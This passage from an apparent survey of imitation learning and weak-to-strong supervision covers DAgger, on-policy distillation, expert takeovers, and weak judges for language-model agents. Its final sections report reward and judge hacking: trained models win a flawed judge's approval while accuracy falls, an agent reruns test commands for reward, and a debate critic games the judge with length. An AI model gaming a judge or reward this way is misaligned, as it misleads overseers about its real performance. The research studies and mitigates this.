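Recordings are still useful for getting a student started. Li and Zhang illustrate this with an agent that walks along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong action is fatal. Occasionally the agent drifts onto a safe slope, where the right action leads back to the edge and a wrong one leads to a rest area that the agent must know how to leave. The supervisor never enters the rest area, so its recordings don't show how to leave it. But a student that learns only by interaction keeps falling off the cliff before it sees much else.

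Combining the two methods solves both problems, because the recordings cover the edge and a few interactive labels cover the rest area. Li and Zhang prove that the combination can match the supervisor with roughly T times fewer recordings than cloning needs. In their simulation, it clearly beat either method alone when it started from 800 recorded steps. With only 200, the student still had to learn its way along the edge first.

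All of these bounds measure how far the student falls short of its supervisor. Li and Zhang list this as a limitation because the supervisor's performance caps the student's, and they leave methods for training a student that surpasses its supervisor to future work.

### On-policy distillation

When the supervisor is a language model, it can provide more than a single action per state. On-policy distillation uses the supervisor's probability for every token the student writes, and training reduces the KL divergence between the two models:

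KL(student, supervisor) = E[ln π_student(a | s) − ln π_supervisor(a | s)]

where the average is over tokens a that the student produces. In effect, each token gets a score of ln π_supervisor − ln π_student. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the supervisor gives it 0.05, the score is −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. If the supervisor gives it 0.9, the score is +0.6 and training makes it more likely.

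DAgger and on-policy distillation both train on states that the student reaches, but they use different labels. In DAgger, the supervisor writes the action it would have taken and the student learns to produce it, so the supervisor can be a human or a commercial model that doesn't reveal its probabilities. On-policy distillation needs the supervisor's probabilities, and it scores only what the student wrote. If a weak student never tries the right command, it will be slow to learn it this way.

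*ATOD* points out that in long tasks, many of an agent's actions are routine and a few are decisive. A plain average over tokens weights each turn by its length, regardless of its importance. *TurnOPD* (2026) therefore gradually shifts toward weighting turns equally, and adjusts how far into the task the student's rollouts run.

### Stronger supervisors in the tests on language-model agents

Three recent studies have applied these ideas to language-model agents, always with a supervisor stronger than the student. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, let the student and supervisor alternate turns. Lauffer and colleagues had the supervisor take over partway through the student's attempt. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) examined how long the supervisor should continue after taking over.

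| Study | Student | Supervisor | Signs that the supervisor is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 and 8 billion parameters | Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion | Solved 29% of the training tasks; the untrained students solved 5% and 2% of similar tasks |
| Lauffer and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | SWE-agent-LM, 32 billion | 28.3% against 13.3% on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software faults |
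| Lauffer and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62% of runs succeeded when it took over; 36% when the student worked alone |
| *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* | Qwen models, 0.5 to 8 billion | Larger models, including Qwen3-235B and GLM-4.6 | On ALFWorld, 93% on training tasks; the student solved about 70% of test tasks |

These experiments can show whether corrections from a better model reduce covariate shift. They can't show whether corrections from a weaker model would help.

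### Alternating turns

Li and colleagues trained their students to repair software over five rounds of 512 tasks each. The supervisor took every turn in the first round, 80% of turns in the second and 60% from then on. It also wrote a label for every turn, including those the student took. The table gives the share of faults repaired on the 466 tasks the researchers could run from SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark.

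| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Imitation of the supervisor's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, supervisor finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Alternating turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The figures come from one study's comparison of training methods for small models, so they don't show what the best agents can do. With 466 tasks, each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, so some of the lead over distillation could be due to chance, although it appears at both model sizes. On 100 held-out tasks from the training collection, the 4B student led distillation by one task.

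Alternating turns also produced more data: up to 2,560 runs over five rounds, before Li and colleagues discarded those without a valid patch, compared with the 684 successful runs used to train the imitation students. But more recorded runs had apparently stopped helping the imitation students. When the team compared 4B students trained on equal numbers of samples, using 100 of the benchmark's tasks, imitation peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%, while alternating turns reached 26%.

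The procedure differs from DAgger because the supervisor's share of turns never fell below 60%. At that level, the student has only about a 1% chance of taking any given five turns in a row. The training runs were therefore more like the supervisor working with frequent interruptions than the student working alone, and DAgger's guarantee doesn't cover them. The interruptions still seem to have exposed the student to many of the states it needed to see. They resemble the noise that DART adds to a demonstrator's actions, except that the disturbances are the student's own mistakes.

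A separate measurement suggests that covariate shift did decrease. Li and colleagues let each 4B student work alone on 100 tasks and measured its divergence from the supervisor on the text the student produced. For the imitation student, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training but later rose to 0.126. For the student trained with alternating turns, it stayed near 0.10 after the initial drop. The distilled student was still at about 0.126 after 3,000 training samples, even though distillation trains directly on this divergence.

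The study also used Claude Opus 4.7 to classify the failed runs. Before training, the 4B student submitted a patch in only 52% of runs. Imitation, distillation and alternating turns all raised this to over 97%, so the student can learn to submit a patch without correction. Among submitted patches that failed, syntax or runtime errors accounted for 20.3% after imitation, 17.6% after distillation and 15.9% after alternating turns.

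Li and colleagues conclude that the main remaining bottleneck is the model's limited context length, because it caused 57.5% of the failures without a submission. But only about ten runs ended that way, while about 71% of all runs ended with a submitted patch that didn't work. The finding that distilled students often got stuck in loops is similarly weak because it rests on about seven runs.

### Taking over partway

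Lauffer and colleagues call their method *on-policy expert corrections*. The student starts a repair, and at a random point within about the first 30 turns the stronger model takes over and finishes it. The stronger model receives the whole history, with no indication that another model produced it. In one run, the student had not found the fault after 29 turns. The stronger model then found it, wrote a patch and tested it.

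When the stronger model takes over and finishes the task, the tests can be run and only the successful repairs kept, which isn't possible with a label for a single turn. The student then trains only on the stronger model's turns. But after the switch, the states depend increasingly on the stronger model's actions, so this method has no DAgger-style guarantee either.

The 32-billion-parameter student repaired 39.0% of the faults on SWE-bench Verified when trained on 961 corrected runs and 961 full demonstrations, and 36.0% when trained on 3,000 full demonstrations and no corrections. Adding more demonstrations to the corrected runs raised the score to 40.0%. Students trained on takeovers after turn 15 scored 32.6%, compared with 31% for takeovers in the first few turns, a difference of only eight tasks out of 500.

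The student's states alone did not account for the benefit. When the 32B student also trained on its own turns from the corrected runs, its score rose only from 31.2% to 31.8%. Training entirely on its own successful runs made it substantially worse. Some runs that passed the tests still contained long stretches in which the model repeated the same command or kept reading files. Such runs were fewer than 4% of the 32B student's total, but leaving them in lowered its score from 40.0% to 36.4%.

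Lauffer and colleagues also measured how far students trained to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet drifted from it. They converted each history into a list of numbers representing its content, then compared the students' distributions with Claude's at each turn. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly. This is direct evidence of covariate shift in language-model agents, but it covers only ten tasks, and the measure would also count a different but equally good approach as drift.

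### How long the supervisor should stay

Having the supervisor finish every task is expensive, and much of the money is spent on states the student would rarely reach alone. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* compares full takeovers with ones that last only a few turns. Each student first learned to imitate a set of demonstrations. The supervisor then continued some of the student's attempts from random points, and the researchers retrained the student on both kinds of data.

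On a benchmark of command-line tasks, three-turn takeovers raised the score by 7.7 percentage points over the initial clone. They beat the best student trained only on demonstrations by 5.4 points, at 83% lower supervision cost. On HotpotQA, which requires searching for evidence to answer a question, two-turn takeovers scored 0.5 points higher than the best clone at 20% lower cost. On ALFWorld, five-turn takeovers cost 22% less than full takeovers and scored 1.8 points lower, a difference within the margin of error. Even full takeovers had no clear advantage on ALFWorld over collecting more demonstrations.

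Single-turn takeovers were usually too short, since one action may not be enough to demonstrate a recovery. On the command-line tasks, three turns scored 7.8 points higher than one and cost only 11% more. Li and Zhang's analysis gives every interactive label the same cost, but with a language model the first label in a takeover costs more than the later ones. The model has to read the student's whole history before its first turn and can reuse most of that work for the turns that follow.

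The study also compared short takeovers with on-policy distillation on ALFWorld. Three-turn takeovers brought the student to 77.2% in unseen households, using 0.67 hours of GPU time. Distillation started from a student at 71.5% and reached at most 72.9%, even after 9.9 hours. Wang and colleagues found much larger gains from distillation on the same benchmark, so which method works better probably depends on the models and how much the student has already learned.

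The cost of supervision fell further when the supervisor took over only attempts that the student had failed. When the researchers also kept only the successful takeovers and trained on just their first few turns, the cost fell by 30% on HotpotQA and 42% on ALFWorld, while accuracy stayed within 0.14 points of training on full, unfiltered takeovers. This method needs a reliable way to tell which attempts failed. The researchers left the command-line tasks out of this comparison because the training data for those tasks had no automatic check.

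## When the corrector is weaker than the student

The language-model agents that learned from corrections in states they reached themselves all had supervisors more capable than they were. When the supervisor is weaker, correction still limits compounding errors by providing labels in states where behavior cloning has none, but it also pulls the student toward the supervisor's choices, even where the student already chooses better.

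DAgger guarantees a limit on how far a student can fall below its supervisor, but not that the student will surpass it. A student that takes the supervisor's action in every state it reaches only matches the supervisor, so its PGR is 0.

Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured this pull on competition mathematics in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*. Their 7-billion-parameter student started at 56.7%, above its 1.5-billion-parameter teacher at 51.3%. On-policy distillation lowered the student's score to about 50%.

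### Flawed labels in the two-condition model

In the two-condition model, training the student on labels for its own states cuts its loss from 37 steps in 100 to about 1, compared with 2 for its supervisor. The student's loss hardly changes if the supervisor is wrong in 2% of the off-course states, the same error rate it has in other states.

But the supervisor labels the on-course states too, with the same share of errors. If the student trains until it reproduces every pattern in the labels, its chance of leaving the course rises from 1% to 2%, and it loses 2 steps in 100, as many as its supervisor. The student gains far more from the extra coverage than it loses by learning the supervisor's errors, but it stays ahead of the supervisor only if it doesn't fit the labels completely.

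A weak supervisor's labels may well be worse in unfamiliar states. Suppose a share w of the off-course labels are wrong, and the student stays off course whenever it copies a wrong one. With e = 0.01, the student spends 0.01 / (1.01 − w) of its time off course in the long run, which is below the supervisor's 2% as long as w is less than 0.51. So a supervisor whose off-course labels are wrong almost half the time can still produce a student better than itself, if the errors are independent from one step to the next.

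Errors that come from not understanding a situation are unlikely to be independent. If the supervisor always gives the wrong label in some kind of state, a student that learns this error stays stuck there, and its errors compound again. Suppose one in ten of the student's departures leads to such a state and each of the others loses it a single step. The student then loses nearly 6 steps in 100, about three times as many as its supervisor, which never enters those states. The two would lose the same number of steps if about one departure in 50 led to such a state. Corrections that are wrong at random half the time do less damage than corrections that are right after nine in ten departures and always wrong after the rest.

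### What the supervisor makes of the student's states

A strong student may reach states that its supervisor misjudges. In the earlier example, the student would finish the rewrite 90% of the time and its supervisor only 10%. If the supervisor has to label a state in the middle of the rewrite, it may sensibly recommend going back to the simple patch, which the supervisor gets right half the time. A student that learns this label lowers its chance of success from 90% to something closer to 50%.

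*Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of what happens when a weak model contributes to a stronger model's work. Two models took turns extending one chain of reasoning, and the stronger one wrote the final answer. Neither model's weights changed during the test. Alone, the stronger model (4 billion parameters) solved 96.9% of 128 math problems. When an untrained model with 1.7 billion parameters took some of the turns, the figure fell to 93.0%. It fell to 89.8% when the small model had first been trained to solve problems better with ordinary reinforcement learning.

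The two drops are five and nine problems, with one sampled answer per problem, so it is uncertain which of the two small models does more harm. On logical reasoning questions, the pair got about two fewer answers right with either one. Still, the results don't support the idea that a weak model's suggestions are harmless to a stronger partner, or that skill at solving problems makes a model good at helping.

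### Letting the supervisor finish the task

A student can outperform its supervisor by using it to test actions rather than choose them. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) proposes an algorithm for this called AggreVaTe. The student acts until a random step and tries an action, then the supervisor finishes the task and the environment returns the outcome. Over many trials, the student learns to choose the actions that lead to the best outcomes when the supervisor finishes the task.

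These results estimate Q_t(s, a) in the performance difference lemma. If the student picks the action with the highest true Q in every state it reaches, no advantage is negative, so it does at least as well as its supervisor. It does better if it ever reaches a state where the supervisor would have chosen a worse action. However, AggreVaTe needs an outcome score, or at least someone who can estimate the remaining cost.

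Ross and Bagnell designed AggreVaTe to fix a weakness of DAgger, which treats every disagreement with the supervisor as equally bad. In their example, a student learns to drive beside a cliff. Once the car goes over the edge, the expert always keeps the wheel straight, which is easy to predict, so the student could achieve high agreement by driving off immediately. AggreVaTe judges actions by their consequences, so it penalizes the student for driving off the cliff.

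It can also correct a systematic mistake, which neither cloning nor DAgger can. The misinformed driver, for example, always goes wrong at the last of 50 junctions. A student that tries a different exit there will sometimes complete the route, and so learns the right one. But the student learns nothing from these trials about the first 49 junctions, because whichever exit it takes at those, the driver then takes over and fails at the last one.

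*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy et al., 2015) addresses this problem with an algorithm called LOLS. After a trial action, the supervisor finishes the task with probability β, and otherwise the student finishes it. Once the student knows the right action at the last decision, its own attempts start to show which action was right at the decision before.

The same change helps with the rewrite. If the supervisor always finishes the rewrite, it succeeds 10% of the time, and the student learns not to start it. With LOLS, the rewrite succeeds with probability 0.1β + 0.9(1 − β). If the simple patch works half the time no matter who finishes it, the rewrite looks better whenever β is below one half.

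LOLS has a guarantee that does not depend on the supervisor's quality. With J now standing for expected loss, so that lower is better,

β × [J(student) − J(supervisor)] + (1 − β) × [J(student) − J(best single change), summed over steps] ≤ Tδ

Here, "best single change" means acting differently at one step and leaving the rest to the student, and δ is the student's error in learning from the trials. If δ is small, the student either does about as well as its supervisor and has little to gain from changing any one decision, or has already improved on its supervisor substantially. But δ may not vanish even with unlimited data. Chang and colleagues also prove that reaching a policy that no single change improves can take on the order of 2^T updates, about a million for a task of 20 steps.

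The approach was tested on dependency parsing, in which a program works through a sentence and decides which word each word depends on. The table gives the percentage of words that the student attached correctly. In all cases the student acted up to the trial action, and in the middle column β was 0.5.

| Supervisor | Supervisor always finishes | Each finishes half the trials | Student always finishes |
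|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Takes arbitrary legal actions | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

When the student finished half the trials, replacing an optimal supervisor with an arbitrary one lowered performance by only about one point. But every trial was scored against correct parses, much as the environment scored the students of Ye and colleagues. The experiment therefore shows that a poor supervisor need not limit a student when a correct score is available, but not that the supervisor's knowledge produced the gain.

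Both algorithms take a lot of computation for agents, because each trial action requires a complete attempt from that point on, and a language model has a huge number of actions to try. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) adapted LOLS to text generation by dropping the random choice of whether the student or the supervisor finishes each attempt. The student learns from the supervisor's completions for a set number of rounds, then switches to reinforcement learning without the supervisor.

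### Training a weak model to be useful

The small models in the *Allspark* experiment got in the way because nobody had trained them to work with a partner. Liang and colleagues therefore trained a small model to do so. It took turns with a frozen copy of itself, and its reward depended on whether the copy then reached the correct answer. This method measures how well a student finishes from the supervisor's contribution, which reverses the roles in AggreVaTe, where the supervisor finishes from the student's action. After training, the researchers replaced the frozen copy with a stronger model.

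With the 4-billion-parameter partner, the trained helper made little difference. The pair solved 96.1% of the math problems and 82.8% of the reasoning questions, while the stronger model alone solved 96.9% and 81.2%. These are differences of one or two questions. Results were better with much larger models. A helper called Inkling-Small raised the larger Inkling model's best score from 78.1% to 81.6% on a set of visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which ask the solver to infer a rule from a few examples. It also raised the accuracy of Kimi K2.6, a model from another developer, by 11.5 percentage points.

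Some of the gain with Kimi may come from a difference in procedure. When the pair ran out of room for reasoning, the system still asked the stronger model for an answer, but a model working alone had to stop reasoning and answer without being asked. The stronger model also learns nothing from the exchange, so it needs its helper every time. The results do suggest that a weak model can help a stronger one if the weak model is rewarded for helping during training, though here too the reward came from correct answers.

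### Transferring a direction of improvement

Another approach starts from the idea that a weak model's *improvement* may be worth copying even if its behavior is not. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, compare two weak models, a better one (π₊) and a worse one (π₋), and apply the difference between them to the student's original probabilities:

target(a | s) ∝ π_original(a | s) × [π₊(a | s) / π₋(a | s)]^α

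The student then trains toward this target on text it writes itself, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the student gives each of two possible next words a probability of 0.5. A small model gave them 0.8 and 0.2 before training and gives them 0.6 and 0.4 afterwards. Because training lowered the small model's probability for the first word, the target with α = 1 gives that word about 0.27 and the second 0.73. Plain distillation would instead push the student toward the first word, because the small model still gives it the higher probability.

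Yu and colleagues applied this to a student with 8 billion parameters, using three sources of contrast. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Better and worse weak model | Their accuracy | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model after and before reinforcement learning | 48.8% and 14.9% | 17.0% | 51.8% |
| 4B model and 0.6B model | 14.9% and 1.7% | 17.0% | 23.0% |
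| 4B model with a correct hint and with a wrong one | 14.9% without hints | 17.0% | 18.4% |

The 4B teacher scored 48.8%. Plain distillation from it brought the student to only 46.5%, while the contrast method raised the student above the teacher. The teacher was weak only in size. Reinforcement learning on correct answers had made it nearly three times as accurate as the untrained student, so most of the student's improvement came from a more capable model. On code, the student trained with the contrast method reached 60.9%, just below the teacher's 61.5%.

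Pairing the 4B and 0.6B models is a purer test, because both were worse than the student and neither had special training for the task. The student still gained 6 points on math, though only 1.2 on code. The student ran with its built-in reasoning mode off, so it probably had unused ability that the contrast could bring out. The hints gave a smaller gain, even though they required a known solution to each problem.

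Feng and colleagues also use the difference a small model's training made, but they treat it as a reward. Reinforcement learning usually penalizes a model for departing from its starting point, with some strength b. For a model that has optimized this objective fully,

ln π_after(y | x) − ln π_before(y | x) = reward(x, y)/b − a constant for each problem x

so the two versions of the small model together store the reward that trained it. When Feng and colleagues used this signal on the 7B student that plain distillation had made worse, its accuracy rose from 56.7% to 63.1%. The teacher in this case really was the weaker model. Even so, the signal ultimately came from checking answers, only on a model that was cheaper to train.

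The signal became less reliable later in long answers. Another student, trained on the first 6,000 tokens of its answers, moved further in the direction the small models indicated than the one trained on the first 2,000, but it scored lower (45.6% against 48.8%). Feng and colleagues suggest that text late in a long answer is out of distribution for the small models, so the difference between them is large but means little. The same problem could affect the late turns of an agent's run, where covariate shift is also likely to be greatest.

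Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, give the weak model less influence. Their student learns from a correct verifier, and the weak model only changes the size of its updates. If g is the update the verifier calls for and d is the direction in which training changed the weak model, the student uses

g + λ(d · g)d

which enlarges the part of g that lies along d, whether it points the same way or the opposite way. When the verifier calls for no change, g is zero and the weak model has no effect. The weak model can speed up learning without becoming the target.

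One of their tests used visual tasks that require tool calls over several turns. Averaged over five points in training, the student scored 67.5, compared with 65.6 for plain distillation and 64.4 for the verifier alone. Its smaller teacher started far ahead, at 67.7 against 54.8, but by the end the student had overtaken it on all four types of task. This test is the closest of these to an agent's situation, but the student learned from both a correct score and a teacher that was at first more capable.

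Park and colleagues also reran the two earlier methods on one set of math problems and two kinds of logic puzzle. The method of Yu and colleagues averaged 49.2%, plain distillation 45.7% and the method of Feng and colleagues 37.8%. The team was testing competitors to its own method, and it kept the settings from the original papers, which may not have suited the new models and tasks. At the least, transferring a direction seems to need careful tuning, which requires a reliable way to tell whether the student is improving.

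### Judging instead of acting

A weak supervisor may be better at judging work than at doing it. Someone who can't fix a program can often tell whether it still crashes. A judge can also accept a solution it couldn't have produced, so it doesn't push the student to copy its methods.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, observes that a single reward at the end of a run becomes sparser and noisier per step as the run gets longer. Developers therefore also train judge models to score individual steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a typical reward for a step as the logarithm of the judge's probability that the step is correct. It warns that a judge that rewards plausible steps instead of valid ones can teach a model to sound right while becoming less reliable.

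Such judges usually learn from weak labels. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) collected such labels for reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another. They asked a language model whether each step was correct, using three different prompts. They also had models continue the reasoning several times from each step, and the step passed this test if at least half of the continuations reached the known answer. A majority vote over all the methods decided the label.

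Counting successful continuations measures the same thing as AggreVaTe, and it also marks a correct step as wrong if the models can't finish from it, as would happen with the rewrite. Chan and colleagues group the labels by how far their sources agree, both on the step and on similar steps, so that training can favor the more reliable groups. Agreement helps filter out random errors, but sources that have the same systematic error will agree on the wrong label.

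### Training against a flawed judge

A judge's errors do more damage when the student is trained to produce answers the judge accepts than when it is trained on a fixed set of labels. The error rate of fixed labels doesn't depend on what the student does, but training on the judge's decisions reinforces whatever the judge accepts, including wrong answers. Suppose a judge correctly rejects 95% of bad patches, and a student that cannot fix a bug submits 100 different bad patches. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. Training then makes the student more likely to produce similar patches.

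Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that training with a weak judge brought both benefit and harm. They trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge that never saw the correct answers. The judge solved 66.7% of the problems on its own. The student started slightly below that level and reached 72.6% at its best, while a copy trained on correct answers reached 77.3%. With the judge's own accuracy as the weak baseline, the PGR is about 0.56.

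The gain did not last. As training continued, the judge's approval kept rising while the student's accuracy fell, and the judge got worse at telling the student's right answers from its wrong ones. Without known correct answers to check against, nobody could tell when to stop training. With an even weaker judge, the decline began sooner.

A judge's approval can rise without the student's accuracy improving first. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics with 12 combinations of student and judge. The judge's approval rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept nearly every answer. When correct scores replaced the judge's in the same training procedure, the larger student's accuracy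 rose by 5.4 points but the smaller student's showed no detectable gain, so the judge was not the only obstacle for the smaller student.

Most of Wang's judges were larger than the students, so a judge doesn't have to be weak to be fooled. Judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones ended up accepting fewer wrong ones, but even the best accepted about half. The accepted mistakes were mostly ordinary ones in fluent solutions. In one, every step was correct until the student added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. The only judge smaller than its student solved the problems about as well as the student did, so the study provides little evidence about judges that are clearly less capable.

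These measurements all come from single answers to mathematics problems. An agent has more ways to earn approval without doing the work. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), a judge rewarded agents for repeatedly fixing and retesting their work, but an agent could earn that reward by running the same test command several times. The researchers added programmed checks that only subtract reward for such behavior, so an agent can't collect points from the checks themselves.

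Before training starts, a judge may also be less accurate than its developers believe. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge's verdicts matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories its developers had used to tune it, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 code repositories.

### Making a weak judge harder to fool

Kenton and colleagues' remedy is debate, in which a second copy of the student criticizes each solution and the judge reads the solution and the criticism before deciding. Because the critic improves along with the student, the judge gets better help as the solutions become harder to assess. Peak accuracy rose to 74.7%, closing 45% of the gap between ordinary training with the judge and training on correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more training steps.

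Debate can be exploited in its own way. In early trials, the critic learned to persuade the judge to reject almost everything by writing at great length, and the researchers had to limit it to 150 words. That limit also restricts honest criticism, which could matter more for a 200-turn run than for a mathematics solution.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a model judged its own answers to school mathematics problems and trained on the verdicts. Zhou had it answer without reasoning first to keep its accuracy low. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Requiring three models from different developers to agree didn't solve the problem, because all three still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

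Making the judge write down its own answer before it used the student's reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2% in a test. If the judge's answer is independent of the student's and it accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its rate of false approval is therefore at most its own error rate on those problems.

This protection is weakest when the supervisor is weak. A judge that solves 60% of such problems could approve up to 40% of wrong answers, and it would reject every correct answer it could not find itself. The student would then earn reward only for agreeing with the judge, so the judge would again act as a labeller and pull the student toward its own level. For an agent's task, the judge would also have to complete the whole task before it could assess the attempt.
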